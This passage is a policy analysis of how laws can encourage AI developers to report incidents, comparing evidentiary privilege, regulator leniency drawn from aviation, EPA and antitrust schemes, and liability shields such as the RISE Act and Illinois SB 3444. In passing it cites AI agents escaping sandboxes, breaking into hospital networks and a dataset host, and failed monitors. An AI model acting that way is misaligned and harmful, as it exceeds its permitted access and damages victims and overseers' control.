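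Disputes arose over reports that hospitals had to write anyway. After a patient died following spinal surgery in Kentucky, her estate asked for the incident report that a nurse had written that day. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that the federal Act did not protect information that state rules already required the hospital to record, so a hospital could not withhold a mandatory record from a patient by also sending it to a safety organisation. The court narrowed this ruling in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), keeping the protection for hospitals that had met their state duties in other ways.

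Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), holding that the federal Act did not override patients' right to see records of medical errors, which voters had added to the state constitution. Some lower courts also protected a document only if the hospital had created it for the sole purpose of reporting. In a 2024 case involving the BayCare Medical Group, a federal appeals court rejected that test because the words "sole purpose" do not appear in the Act.

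H.R. 9477 includes a limit that hospitals spent years resisting in court. But its protection would go further than the Kentucky ruling, which kept a mandatory record available to the patient and protected only the extra work a hospital did voluntarily. H.R. 9477 makes reporting compulsory and would protect the mandatory report itself. If a state also required developers to record the same incident, a court would have to decide which law prevailed.

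The Patient Safety Act suggests a better test for protection than a document's purpose. An AI law could protect the developer's analysis, whoever in the company read it, while leaving logs, instructions to the model and the sequence of events open to anyone with a claim. Engineers could then repair the monitor using a frank review that would stay out of court. The hospital would lose the developer's opinion of its own mistakes, which is a real loss, but the hospital's experts could form their own opinion from the logs. The law would have to require developers to keep detailed logs, since a company could otherwise put everything of value into the protected analysis.

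### What victims, researchers and the public lose

A claimant in an American federal court must set out a plausible case before discovery begins. A hospital that has lost data but does not know which company's agent took it therefore cannot get to discovery, where it could demand the logs. If the developer's report is the only document that connects the company to the loss, keeping the report confidential prevents the hospital from pursuing its claim at all.

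H.R. 9477 does not require anyone to tell the hospital. Commerce may use a report to respond to a risk, but it may also decide that no risk remains. CIRCIA goes further, directing CISA to review each report immediately, look for a continuing threat and send anonymised warnings to those who need them. An AI law should go further still and require developers to notify identifiable victims directly, with enough facts to find the damage in their own systems. The notice should not be protected from use as evidence, because its purpose is to inform the people who were harmed.

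Secrecy can also weaken claims over later incidents. In a negligence case, a claimant often has to show that the company knew, or should have known, of the danger. Suppose that in January, two months before the hospital break-in, the developer reported a near miss in which the same monitor failed. The bill would keep that report out of the hospital's case, even though it proves that the developer knew. The hospital could still ask for January's logs and chat messages, but they are much harder to interpret than a report whose author explained the fault.

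Researchers would lose a record of how AI systems fail. According to Hoefer, a collection of reports can show, for example, which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming test results seldom lead to harm. Evaluators could use these findings to choose what to test for, and insurers could use them to learn which precautions reduce risk. H.R. 9477 requires no public summary. California must produce one each year from January 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information, for the legislature and the governor.

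Anonymity is hard to preserve in an industry with so few companies. A summary that mentioned an attack by hundreds of agents on a site that hosts AI datasets would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the news. Officials could make their summaries too vague to identify anyone, but then nobody would learn anything from them. It would be more useful to publish the technical facts after a delay, such as a year after the developer fixed the fault, and to remove the company's name where that was still possible. Some readers would guess the name, which would embarrass the developer somewhat, but the report itself would still be inadmissible.

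Confidentiality also makes it harder to tell whether the government is doing its job. If Commerce received 40 reports of agents escaping their sandboxes and acted on two, the public could not tell whether the other 38 were trivial. Annual counts of reports received, warnings issued and models restricted would disclose no trade secrets. CIRCIA already requires the agency that administers it to publish how often it has sent information requests and subpoenas to companies it suspects of not reporting.

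## Leniency from regulators for those who report

Even if a law keeps a developer's report from being used in court, a regulator that can prove the facts another way may still fine the developer. Enforcement leniency removes or reduces that fine but does not affect victims' claims.

Leniency is worth only as much as the penalty the regulator waives. In the earlier example, the developer owed the hospital $100 million. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, so waiving that fine would hardly affect the decision to report. Leniency matters more for near misses and dangerous capabilities, where nobody has a claim for damages. Suppose a near miss violates a developer's own safety framework, and the regulator would fine the developer $20 million. A report costs $0.5 million to prepare, and there is a 10% chance that the event becomes known without one. Without leniency,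 reporting costs $20.5 million and silence costs $2 million on average, so the law would need an extra penalty of more than $185 million for discovered silence to make reporting the cheaper choice. With full leniency, reporting costs only $0.5 million, and the developer reports even if there is no extra penalty for silence.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. The following year the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), invited pilots to report near misses and offered not to punish them. Many pilots did not trust a regulator with these reports, so in 1976 NASA began collecting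 them through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

The staff who read the reports are retired controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots, according to NASA. NASA sends back the strip of each form that has the reporter's name on it, as proof of filing. It then deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report, according to an FAA circular. The FAA has committed not to ask for the reports or use them, "or information derived therefrom", in enforcement. This explicitly bars derivative use, unlike the AI Incident Reporting Act.

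The FAA can still learn of a violation from its own sources. If a pilot climbs above the assigned altitude, for example, radar records it and the FAA can open a case. The FAA may then put the violation on the pilot's record, but according to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a pilot-training guide, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
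- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that the pilot lacked the competence or qualifications to fly.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can extend the deadline for good cause, according to its *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*. Under the "should have known" wording, a pilot can't gain time by not checking.

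Reports of crimes and accidents earn no leniency, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names attached. A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule without committing a crime also loses the penalty waiver, but the report stays confidential. Pilots can file as many reports as they like, but in practice they can use the waiver only about once every five years, because a violation on the record counts against them even if the FAA waived the penalty.

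#### What happened to reporting

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and has recently received about 8,000. More flights and easier electronic forms account for some of this growth, and nobody knows how many mistakes pilots don't report. One of the few estimates of coverage, from a study cited by Wei and Heim, is that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. These collisions are rarely anyone's fault, so 91% is probably close to the best that any reporting scheme can achieve.

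Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment and newspaper coverage if they reported their own errors. In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory, gave controllers immunity from penalties if they reported within 72 hours, and made it an offence to breach the confidentiality of a report. The immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol. The air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the Global Aviation Information Network, a group of airlines, regulators and manufacturers.

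A jump that large is hard to explain without the new law. But the law introduced a duty, an immunity and a promise of secrecy together, so the figures don't separate their effects. They also don't measure how serious the reports were or whether flying became safer. The Danish case mainly supports combining leniency with a duty to report, since controllers were safe if they reported but broke the law if they kept quiet.

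#### Airlines

Both schemes protect individuals, whereas an AI law would mostly deal with companies. The FAA has a separate scheme for airlines. If an airline discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and agrees on a lasting fix, the FAA sends it a letter of correction instead of a fine.

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used this scheme to disclose that it had missed mandatory checks for fatigue cracks on 46 planes. Southwest told the FAA that it had stopped the violation, but it operated another 1,451 flights with those planes before it had checked them all. Six of the planes had cracks. Two FAA inspectors told Congress that their supervisor was too close to the airline and had let the flights continue. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

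The airline had met the conditions on paper, but the scheme had nobody independent to check that the planes were on the ground. An AI regulator would face a similar risk, because its staff would deal with the same few companies every week and might hope to work for them later.

### Environmental violations

In the early 1990s, American companies complained that auditing their own factories gave regulators evidence against them, as had happened to Coors. Pfaff and Sanchirico write that several states responded by making audit documents confidential and inadmissible in court, and that some proposed immunity for firms that reported and corrected violations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose a more limited approach. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, revised in 2000, it reduces its own fines. The policy is a guideline for EPA officials deciding whom to prosecute and what settlement to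 accept, so it gives companies less certainty than a statute would.

A fine under environmental law usually has two parts, the EPA explains. The "gravity" part reflects how serious the violation was, and the other part recovers whatever the company gained by breaking the law. A company can avoid the whole gravity part if it meets nine conditions, which the EPA sets out in the text of the policy:

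- It found the violation through an audit or a similar systematic check.
- No law, permit or settlement required the check that revealed the violation.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) lengthened this deadline, which had been 10 days.
- It came forward before an inspection, a lawsuit or a complaint would probably have exposed the violation.
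- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any damage.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, and the violation was not part of a pattern across its sites in the past five.
- The violation did not cause serious actual harm, create an imminent and substantial danger, or break a court order or settlement.
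- It cooperated with the EPA.

The EPA reduces the part of the penalty based on the violation's gravity by 75% for a company that meets every condition except systematic discovery, according to FedCenter, a government website on environmental compliance. Whether or not the company meets that condition, the EPA can still recover what the company gained from the violation. The agency generally will not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that qualifies.

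Suppose a factory saved 3 by not installing a filter, and the gravity part of the fine would be 10. If the EPA has a 30% chance of catching it, staying silent costs the factory 3.9 on average (30% of 13). With a full waiver, the factory pays back the 3 and spends 0.5 on the report, for a total of 3.5, so it is better off reporting. With the 75% reduction, it pays 6 in total and is better off staying silent. A partial waiver is therefore most useful where the regulator has a good chance of finding violations on its own.

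#### Who confesses, and to what

The EPA counted about 670 organisations that had disclosed violations at more than 2,700 sites by October 1999. In one of the best-known cases, the telephone company GTE disclosed some 600 violations at 314 sites, such as failing to tell local emergency planners about the acid in its backup batteries. It paid about $52,000, roughly what it had saved by not complying.

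The GTE violations were minor paperwork cases, which Pfaff and Sanchirico found to be common among disclosures. Their comparison of disclosed cases with those the EPA found itself probably exaggerates the difference, because inspectors choose their targets and tend to pursue serious pollution. It still suggests that a scheme can attract thousands of disclosures without revealing much about the worst conduct. The conditions encourage this result, since a company that has caused serious harm does not qualify for leniency. Minor disclosures still have some value, because firefighters entering a burning telephone exchange would want to know about the acid inside.

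*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, uses records of disclosures, inspections and penalties to study which facilities disclose their own violations. It found that a facility was more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected it or taken other enforcement action against it. Immunity from prosecution for disclosed violations also made disclosure more likely. The first finding is evidence against replacing inspections with leniency, because a company that is never inspected has little reason to disclose its violations.

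*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also by Short and Toffel, found better conduct only among self-policing facilities with clean records. It compared facilities that had disclosed with similar ones that had not, which cannot entirely rule out that the managers who chose to disclose were already planning to clean up. The safest conclusion for a regulator is that a confession from a company with a poor record is no reason to inspect it less.

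### Antitrust: leniency for the first to confess

Every company in a price-fixing cartel knows about the crime and can report the others, and the US Justice Department uses this to break up cartels. Since 1993 it has granted automatic immunity from criminal prosecution to the first company that confesses before an investigation begins, and to that company's cooperating employees. Later applicants may get a reduced fine but cannot get full immunity through the programme.

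The company must end its part in the cartel, make a full confession as a company, cooperate throughout the investigation and do its best to compensate the victims. It does not qualify if it forced others to join or was clearly the leader. In 2022 the department added that the company must report promptly after discovering the crime and improve its compliance programme. A company that lacks the full facts can ask for a "marker", which holds its place in line for a limited time while its lawyers investigate.

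Victims of a cartel can still sue a company that has been granted leniency. American law normally allows them three times their loss, but if the company helps them with their lawsuits, it pays only the actual loss on its own sales. The victims give up some of the damages beyond their loss and gain a witness who knows how the cartel worked, which leaves some of them better off.

Suppose a cartel member would pay 100 in fines and damages if caught, but only 40 in damages if it confessed first. The authorities have a 30% chance of uncovering the cartel on their own. If the company is sure the others will stay silent, silence costs it 30 on average, which is less than 40, so it does not confess. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that another member will confess first, silence costs it 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 on average, so it confesses. The fear that another member will confess first gives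 each company a reason to confess, even if the government hires no more investigators.

Leniency applications rose from about one a year before 1993 to more than one a month afterwards, according to Justice Department officials. The increase could mean that leniency exposed more cartels, or that companies confessed to cartels the government would have found anyway. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to separate leniency's effect on detection from its effect on deterrence. Nobody can count hidden cartels, so he looked at the timing of those the government uncovered over 20 years. If leniency makes detection easier, the number uncovered should jump as soon as the policy begins. If it also discourages companies from forming cartels, the number should later fall below its old level, because there are fewer to find.

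The records showed both changes. In Miller's model, leniency raised the rate of detection by 62% and lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59%. These estimates depend on the model, and a later fall in discoveries could also mean that surviving cartels had learned to hide better. Prosecutors also began pursuing international cartels with larger fines during the 1990s. This is still the best evidence that leniency can reduce serious wrongdoing, and it comes from a scheme with prison sentences and heavy fines for those who do not confess first.

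### How much carries over to AI

Aviation regulators can forgive individual mistakes because a single report usually concerns an ordinary error, and the lessons come from thousands of reports. An AI regulator would receive a few reports from a few companies, and one of them might describe a catastrophe. The aviation, Danish and EPA schemes all withhold full leniency for the most serious events. An AI scheme that did the same would offer full leniency for near misses, dangerous capabilities and incidents that caused little damage.

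Officials most need a quick report when serious damage is still spreading. If a developer's AI agents are moving through hospital networks and the law offers no leniency for reporting it, the developer may spend two days looking for a way to avoid blame. A fixed reduction in the regulator's fine for reporting within hours, perhaps a quarter, would preserve most of the deterrent. The law should also heavily penalise failure to report, because a quarter off the fine will not persuade a company that expects to escape detection.

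Removing names from reports would do little to protect developers. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but officials would recognise most frontier developers from a description of the model. An AI reporting scheme could still copy the separation between NASA, which receives pilots' safety reports, and the FAA, which enforces the rules. The Commerce Department would then be a poor recipient, since it can take models off the market. NIST has no enforcement powers of its own, but it is part of Commerce, so Congress would need to bar it from passing reports to the officials who can restrict models.

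The aviation schemes also rely on the FAA's power over pilots' licences. AI engineers have no licence, so a regulator has little to waive for them personally, and they have more to fear from their employers than from the regulator. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including dispatchers, technicians and flight attendants. A similar programme for AI engineers would need their companies to promise not to discipline them for honest mistakes.

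The race to confess in antitrust cases depends on several companies knowing the same secret. When a model misbehaves inside its developer's laboratory, no rival can confess first, but other companies sometimes know about the failure. An outside firm helped to run the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations, and two developers separately found the weaknesses in internet cryptography. A cloud provider might notice an agent's traffic before the developer does. If only the first of these companies to report could get full leniency, each would have reason to hurry. But a developer might then tell its partners less about failures, or write contracts that forbid them to report. The law would have to make such contracts void.

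The rules on repeat violations would need the most changes. A pilot might break a rule once in several years, but a frontier developer runs agents millions of times. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. A five-year bar after one violation would exclude every large developer from leniency almost immediately and remove their reason to report the next event. It would make more sense to deny leniency only if the same failure recurs after the deadline for fixing it.

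The EPA's requirement that violations be discovered voluntarily would also cause problems if a law required developers to test for dangerous capabilities. A dangerous result from a required test would not qualify for leniency, although those are the results the government most wants to see. An AI scheme should grant leniency whether or not the law required the test, and deal with weak testing separately.

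### The federal position in late 2026

In October, the leaders of the White House task force on AI, which calls itself the Super Intelligence Force, warned AI companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They did not say what the punishment would be, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. That meeting started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

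Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is responsible for building a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also helps lead the task force. Days after AI companies signed the White House accord in September, his commission laid the groundwork for legal action against them over product safety, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. A developer might reasonably worry that the commission's lawyers would see what it reports to the task force.

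On 12 November the task force met again and discussed relief from liability, though accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News, relaying a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official, wrote that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. The official said that agencies' incident-response standards might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information. Bloomberg described this as a shift from threatening AI companies to offering them incentives.

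The other accounts describe relief for companies that suffer attacks. Geller reported in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force wanted regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. The White House statement he quoted refers to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". A Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA says that officials discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The report treats Michael's work on reporting standards for AI developers as a separate subject.

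The narrower account is more likely to be right, because it matches the wording of the statement. Under it, Hugging Face could expect leniency over the July breach, since OpenAI's agents attacked it, but OpenAI could not. An AI developer would benefit only as a victim, for example if criminals used AI to break into its servers and steal a model's weights. Policy towards developers, including October's warning to them, would be unchanged. The administration had not announced a mandatory reporting requirement by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

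Whichever account is right, the offer is weak. The task force can urge agencies to hold back, but it cannot stop states or private parties from suing. A 12-month promise may also expire while a company can still be penalized, because federal agencies usually have five years to seek a civil penalty. Unless the relief permanently covers events reported during the 12 months, a company that reports in March could be fined two years later. If agencies excuse every company that AI attackers overwhelm, whether or not it reports, they give up penalties without getting information in return.

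### Conditions for an AI pilot

GovAI's proposed test of safe harbours could start with leniency, because a regulator can withdraw leniency more easily than a legislature can restore victims' rights. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (2025), Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold call safe harbours that limit tort liability "a risky bet" while the size of AI's risks is uncertain and the industry lacks proven ways to reduce them. A pilot that waived only the regulator's fines would leave tort liability in place. The older schemes suggest the following conditions.

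- The regulator should state in a binding rule which penalties it will waive, and the waiver should last after the pilot ends. Otherwise a developer cannot tell what a confession is worth, which is the main weakness of the November proposal.
- An office without enforcement powers should receive the reports. Enforcement staff could still bring cases with evidence they find themselves, as the FAA does with radar.
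- The developer should send a short first notice within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that the event happened, and before a victim, journalist or official has asked about it. Like an antitrust marker, the notice would hold its place while engineers establish the details. This stops companies from waiting to see whether anyone finds out.
- Leniency should exclude deliberate violations, and the test should be what people at the company decided. An agent's escape may surprise everyone, but if a manager had switched off its monitor to meet a launch date, the company should not qualify.
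- The developer should stop the dangerous activity and repair the fault by a fixed date, and an outsider should check that it has. Southwest's flights show why. GovAI also recommends that developers make plans to fix failures and that somebody follow up on them. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), and those auditors could do this work if they reported to the regulator as well as to the company paying them.
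- The developer should preserve its logs from the moment of discovery. GovAI wants the law to specify which data companies must keep. Without such a rule, a company could confess to a small failure and delete the evidence of a larger one.
- The developer should pay back what it gained from the violation. If skipping a two-week security review let it launch early and earn an extra $30 million, it should lose the $30 million even if it confesses the next day. Otherwise it would pay to launch first and report afterwards.
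- It should notify any victims it can identify and leave their claims alone, so that the price of leniency does not fall on them.

The regulator would also have to find out whether the pilot worked. Random assignment would reveal little with only six or so companies, and any additional reports might be trivial, as many of the EPA's disclosures were. A better measure is the share of reportable events that developers report. Before the pilot begins, auditors could examine a random sample of each company's test runs and count how many of the serious events in it had been reported to the government. Suppose they found 20 such events, of which the companies had reported five. If a similar sample a year later also contained 20 and the companies had reported 15, reporting would have risen from 25% to 75%. Some of that rise might come from the audits themselves, since companies report more when they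 expect inspectors. To check, the regulator could run the same audits on events that don't qualify for leniency, such as those that caused serious harm, and compare how the two reporting rates changed.

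## Immunity from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure

A victim can still sue after a regulator waives a fine. Civil immunity bars that lawsuit, and legislators in Washington and Illinois have proposed offering it to AI developers that publish information about their models. "Immunity" can mean two very different things: that nobody may sue a company for having made a report, or that nobody may sue it for the harm itself.

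### Immunity for making a report

American banks must tell the Treasury about transactions that look criminal, and a customer reported by mistake may want to sue. Federal law has protected banks from such lawsuits since 1992. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31* (2017), a bank and its staff "shall not be liable to any person" for such a disclosure, regardless of other laws or the customer's contract.

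In 1997, Palmer Stoutt, a company president, sued Banco Popular de Puerto Rico for malicious prosecution, unlawful arrest and imprisonment, and defamation. According to FindLaw's *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico*, the trial court ruled for the bank because of the safe harbour. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2003.

Courts have disagreed about how far the protection reaches, as Money Laundering News' *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018) explains. The law firm Willkie notes that some courts protect only reports made in good faith, although the statute has no such condition. Congress did include one in a similar law on reports of suspected terrorism, which requires good faith and "objectively reasonable suspicion" (OpenJurist, *6 USC 1104*). That wording better protects innocent people who are reported, but it lets them sue over whether the suspicion was reasonable,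 and the immunity exists to prevent such lawsuits. Withdrawing protection only from reports the company knew were false would be a reasonable compromise.

A bank's immunity covers only the disclosure. If an employee steals from a customer and the bank reports the theft, the customer can still sue over the stolen money. The statute also does not prevent the government from bringing civil or criminal cases.

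AI developers need this protection less than banks do because they mostly report their own failures, but they still need some. A customer might sue a developer for telling the police that the customer had asked its model for help with a pathogen. An outside testing firm might sue for defamation or breach of a confidentiality agreement if a developer's report said the firm had connected a model to the internet. Immunity like that given to banks would stop these lawsuits without affecting a hospital's claim over a break-in. It would also cover voluntary reports, including those of events below a law's reporting threshold.

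Under the banking rule, a bank isn't liable for failing to tell people named in a report that it has made one, because a warning might help a criminal escape. Copying this provision into an AI law would be dangerous, because a developer could use it to argue that it wasn't liable for failing to inform a hospital named in its report.

Banks, casinos, securities firms and other financial businesses together filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Because these businesses also face heavy penalties for failing to report, the total doesn't show how much the immunity matters. It is an example of what can happen when a business risks a lot by missing a report and almost nothing by filing a needless one.

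### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. The bill would give AI developers immunity from lawsuits over the harm itself, but only when a "learned professional" was using the product to serve a client. A learned professional is someone with a licence, professional standards to follow and independent judgement, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer. If a doctor relied on an AI tool that recommended the wrong dose, the patient could not sue the tool's developer, provided the developer had met the bill's conditions.

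Before releasing the product, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification, and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, test results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including those hidden from users and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer may redact trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and the ways it fails.

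The developer has 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a "new and material failure mode". If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for harm that occurs after the deadline and results from the missing update.

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 June that its tool misreads one laboratory's kidney tests and recommends double the safe dose. The developer must publish the fault by 1 July but publishes it on 20 July. One patient receives the double dose on 20 June and another on 10 July.

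- The first patient has no claim based on the late update, because she was injured before the deadline. She could argue that staying silent for 19 days was reckless, but the developer would reply that Congress had allowed it 30.
- The second patient can sue if she shows that an update would have prevented her injury. If her doctor never reads model cards, she will probably fail.

The clock starts when the developer "discovers" the fault, so a developer that doesn't investigate complaints keeps its immunity for longer.

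The bill does not protect recklessness or wilful misconduct, and it preserves state-law claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital is not helping a professional serve a client, so the hospital could still sue. Patients could also sue their doctor. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) stresses that professionals would keep their duty to check an AI system's output and take responsibility for their advice.

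However, a patient can lose both claims. If the doctor checked the tool as carefully as a good doctor would and still missed the fault, the doctor was not negligent, and the developer is immune. The immunity also covers claims by people who aren't clients. If an engineer used AI to design a bridge and the bridge collapsed, pedestrians who had never hired the engineer would also be unable to sue the AI's developer.

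### Illinois SB 3444

State senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. It would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come from the model either helping someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person had done it.

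This threshold is backwards for victims. A developer whose agent killed 99 people would face every family's claim, but a developer whose agent killed 100 could owe nothing to anyone. In court, the developer would have a reason to argue that the damage was greater than it looked, and the victims would have a reason to argue that it was smaller.

To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report on its test results at release. These conditions are weaker than they first appear:

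- The developer writes the protocol. It must state "whether and how" outsiders will assess the risks, so a protocol stating that none will seems to qualify.
- The developer must follow the protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. It could stop monitoring the model the next day and remain immune, unless a court found that reckless.
- A new model needs neither document if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it has already evaluated.
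- A developer with a similar protocol also qualifies if it agrees to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or to let a US federal agency evaluate its models. An agreement is enough, whether or not the developer keeps to it.

Read literally, the provision treats a developer that takes the EU or federal route as having met every condition, including the one about recklessness. The official summary suggests that the drafters meant only the publication requirements, and a court would probably interpret the provision that way.

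#### Support and retreat

OpenAI backed the bill in April. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice praised the approach for focusing on "what matters most", namely reducing serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

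In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the bill's liability safe harbour. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because of its other provisions and had been "silent" on this one, according to Miller's May 2026 post *It's just a bill* on the political news site Capitol Fax. This is hard to reconcile with the April endorsement, because the bill contained little besides the safe harbour and the conditions for getting it.

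In March 2025 the company proposed liability protections for companies that voluntarily let the federal government review their models (Insurance Journal, 2025). By June 2026 its position had changed, and its federal blueprint opposed "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms, though that wording leaves room for narrower ones. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint does not settle whether following its rules would excuse a developer from liability or would only be evidence that the developer had taken care.

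#### What became of the bills

Neither bill has become law. The RISE Act was supposed to take effect in December 2025 but is still in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, and will lapse when this Congress ends. SB 3444 missed its committee deadlines and went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

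Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Before signing it, Governor JB Pritzker warned against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people, the Daily Herald reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to publish documents similar to those in SB 3444 and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but does not give them immunity in return. The summary in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but no liability shield.

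SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue, since only the attorney general can enforce it. But someone injured by an AI system can still sue for negligence, and Illinois courts generally treat the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence.

The White House has proposed another immunity, which would not require developers to disclose anything. According to the Institute for Security + Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, the White House's legislative framework would stop states from holding developers liable when other people use their systems unlawfully. It would protect a developer whose model helped a terrorist, but not one whose agent hacked a hospital on its own.

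### Documents instead of incident reports

Both bills reward developers for publishing documents, but neither requires them to report incidents to the government. A model card or safety protocol describes what a developer knew or planned before something went wrong, so a hospital couldn't learn from it that an AI agent had stolen its passwords the night before. SB 3444 comes closest to incident reporting through its EU route, since the EU's rules include reporting deadlines, but those reports would go to EU authorities. The RISE Act's 30-day update would at least make a newly discovered fault public, though it would not have to mention who had been hurt. New York and Illinois allow only three days for reporting a critical safety incident.

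A legislature could instead offer immunity for prompt incident reports. In the earlier example of a break-in that did $100 million of damage, silence cost the developer $30 million on average and a report cost $5 million to prepare. With full immunity, the developer would report even if no law punished silence. But the break-in would cost it only $5 million rather than $30 million, and the hospital would receive nothing rather than $30 million on average. When the law kept the report out of evidence and fined developers for silence, the developer also reported, but it paid $45 million and the hospital recovered $40 million.

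Granting immunity for harms above a high threshold is an even worse way to obtain reports. Protection is most useful for encouraging reports of events that are easy to hide, and nobody can hide the deaths of 100 people. A report could still help investigators, who might not know which company's model was involved, but SB 3444 would have protected a developer whether or not it disclosed its model's role.

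### The case for immunity

Supporters argue that companies disclose less when they fear lawsuits. As Haykel describes the theory, immunity encourages them to be "fully open about their practices", which helps others prevent harm. The fear is real, but a law that keeps reports out of evidence addresses much of it and harms victims less than immunity would. SB 3444 also offered a very large reward for documents that the biggest developers already had to publish in California. The RISE Act would produce more disclosure, since state laws do not require developers to publish their hidden instructions, and it would apply to companies too small for those laws to cover. Congress could simply require publication, as the states have done. Immunity makes more sense if Congress would not pass such a requirement without it.

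A second argument is that courts are bad at judging new technology. The RISE Act's findings state that AI systems are too opaque for legal systems "to fairly allocate responsibility when errors occur". This is a good argument for the model card, which would help a judge allocate responsibility, but a weak one for immunity, because immunity would take that decision away from the judge.

So far, courts do not seem to have been hard on developers. Haykel notes that American courts have usually treated software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability rules. Tesla and Uber escaped liability in most cases over self-driving crashes until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly responsible for a death involving its Autopilot system. In a more ordinary case, Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer false advice about a discount, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible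 for what appeared on its website.

Hindsight is a more serious worry. After a disaster, a jury may think a precaution was obviously necessary even if few experts thought so beforehand. Developers could reasonably want to know in advance what counts as enough care, but a law can define that without excusing those who fall short.

Supporters also want uniform rules. Niedermeyer warned Illinois legislators against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". Immunity in one state would do little to reduce that patchwork, because victims in other states could often sue under their own laws, and SB 3444 would have added another inconsistent rule. The federal RISE Act would create uniformity, but so would a federal law that held developers liable on the same terms in every state. OpenAI's later support for matching state laws without immunity suggests that a company can want uniform rules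 without wanting immunity.

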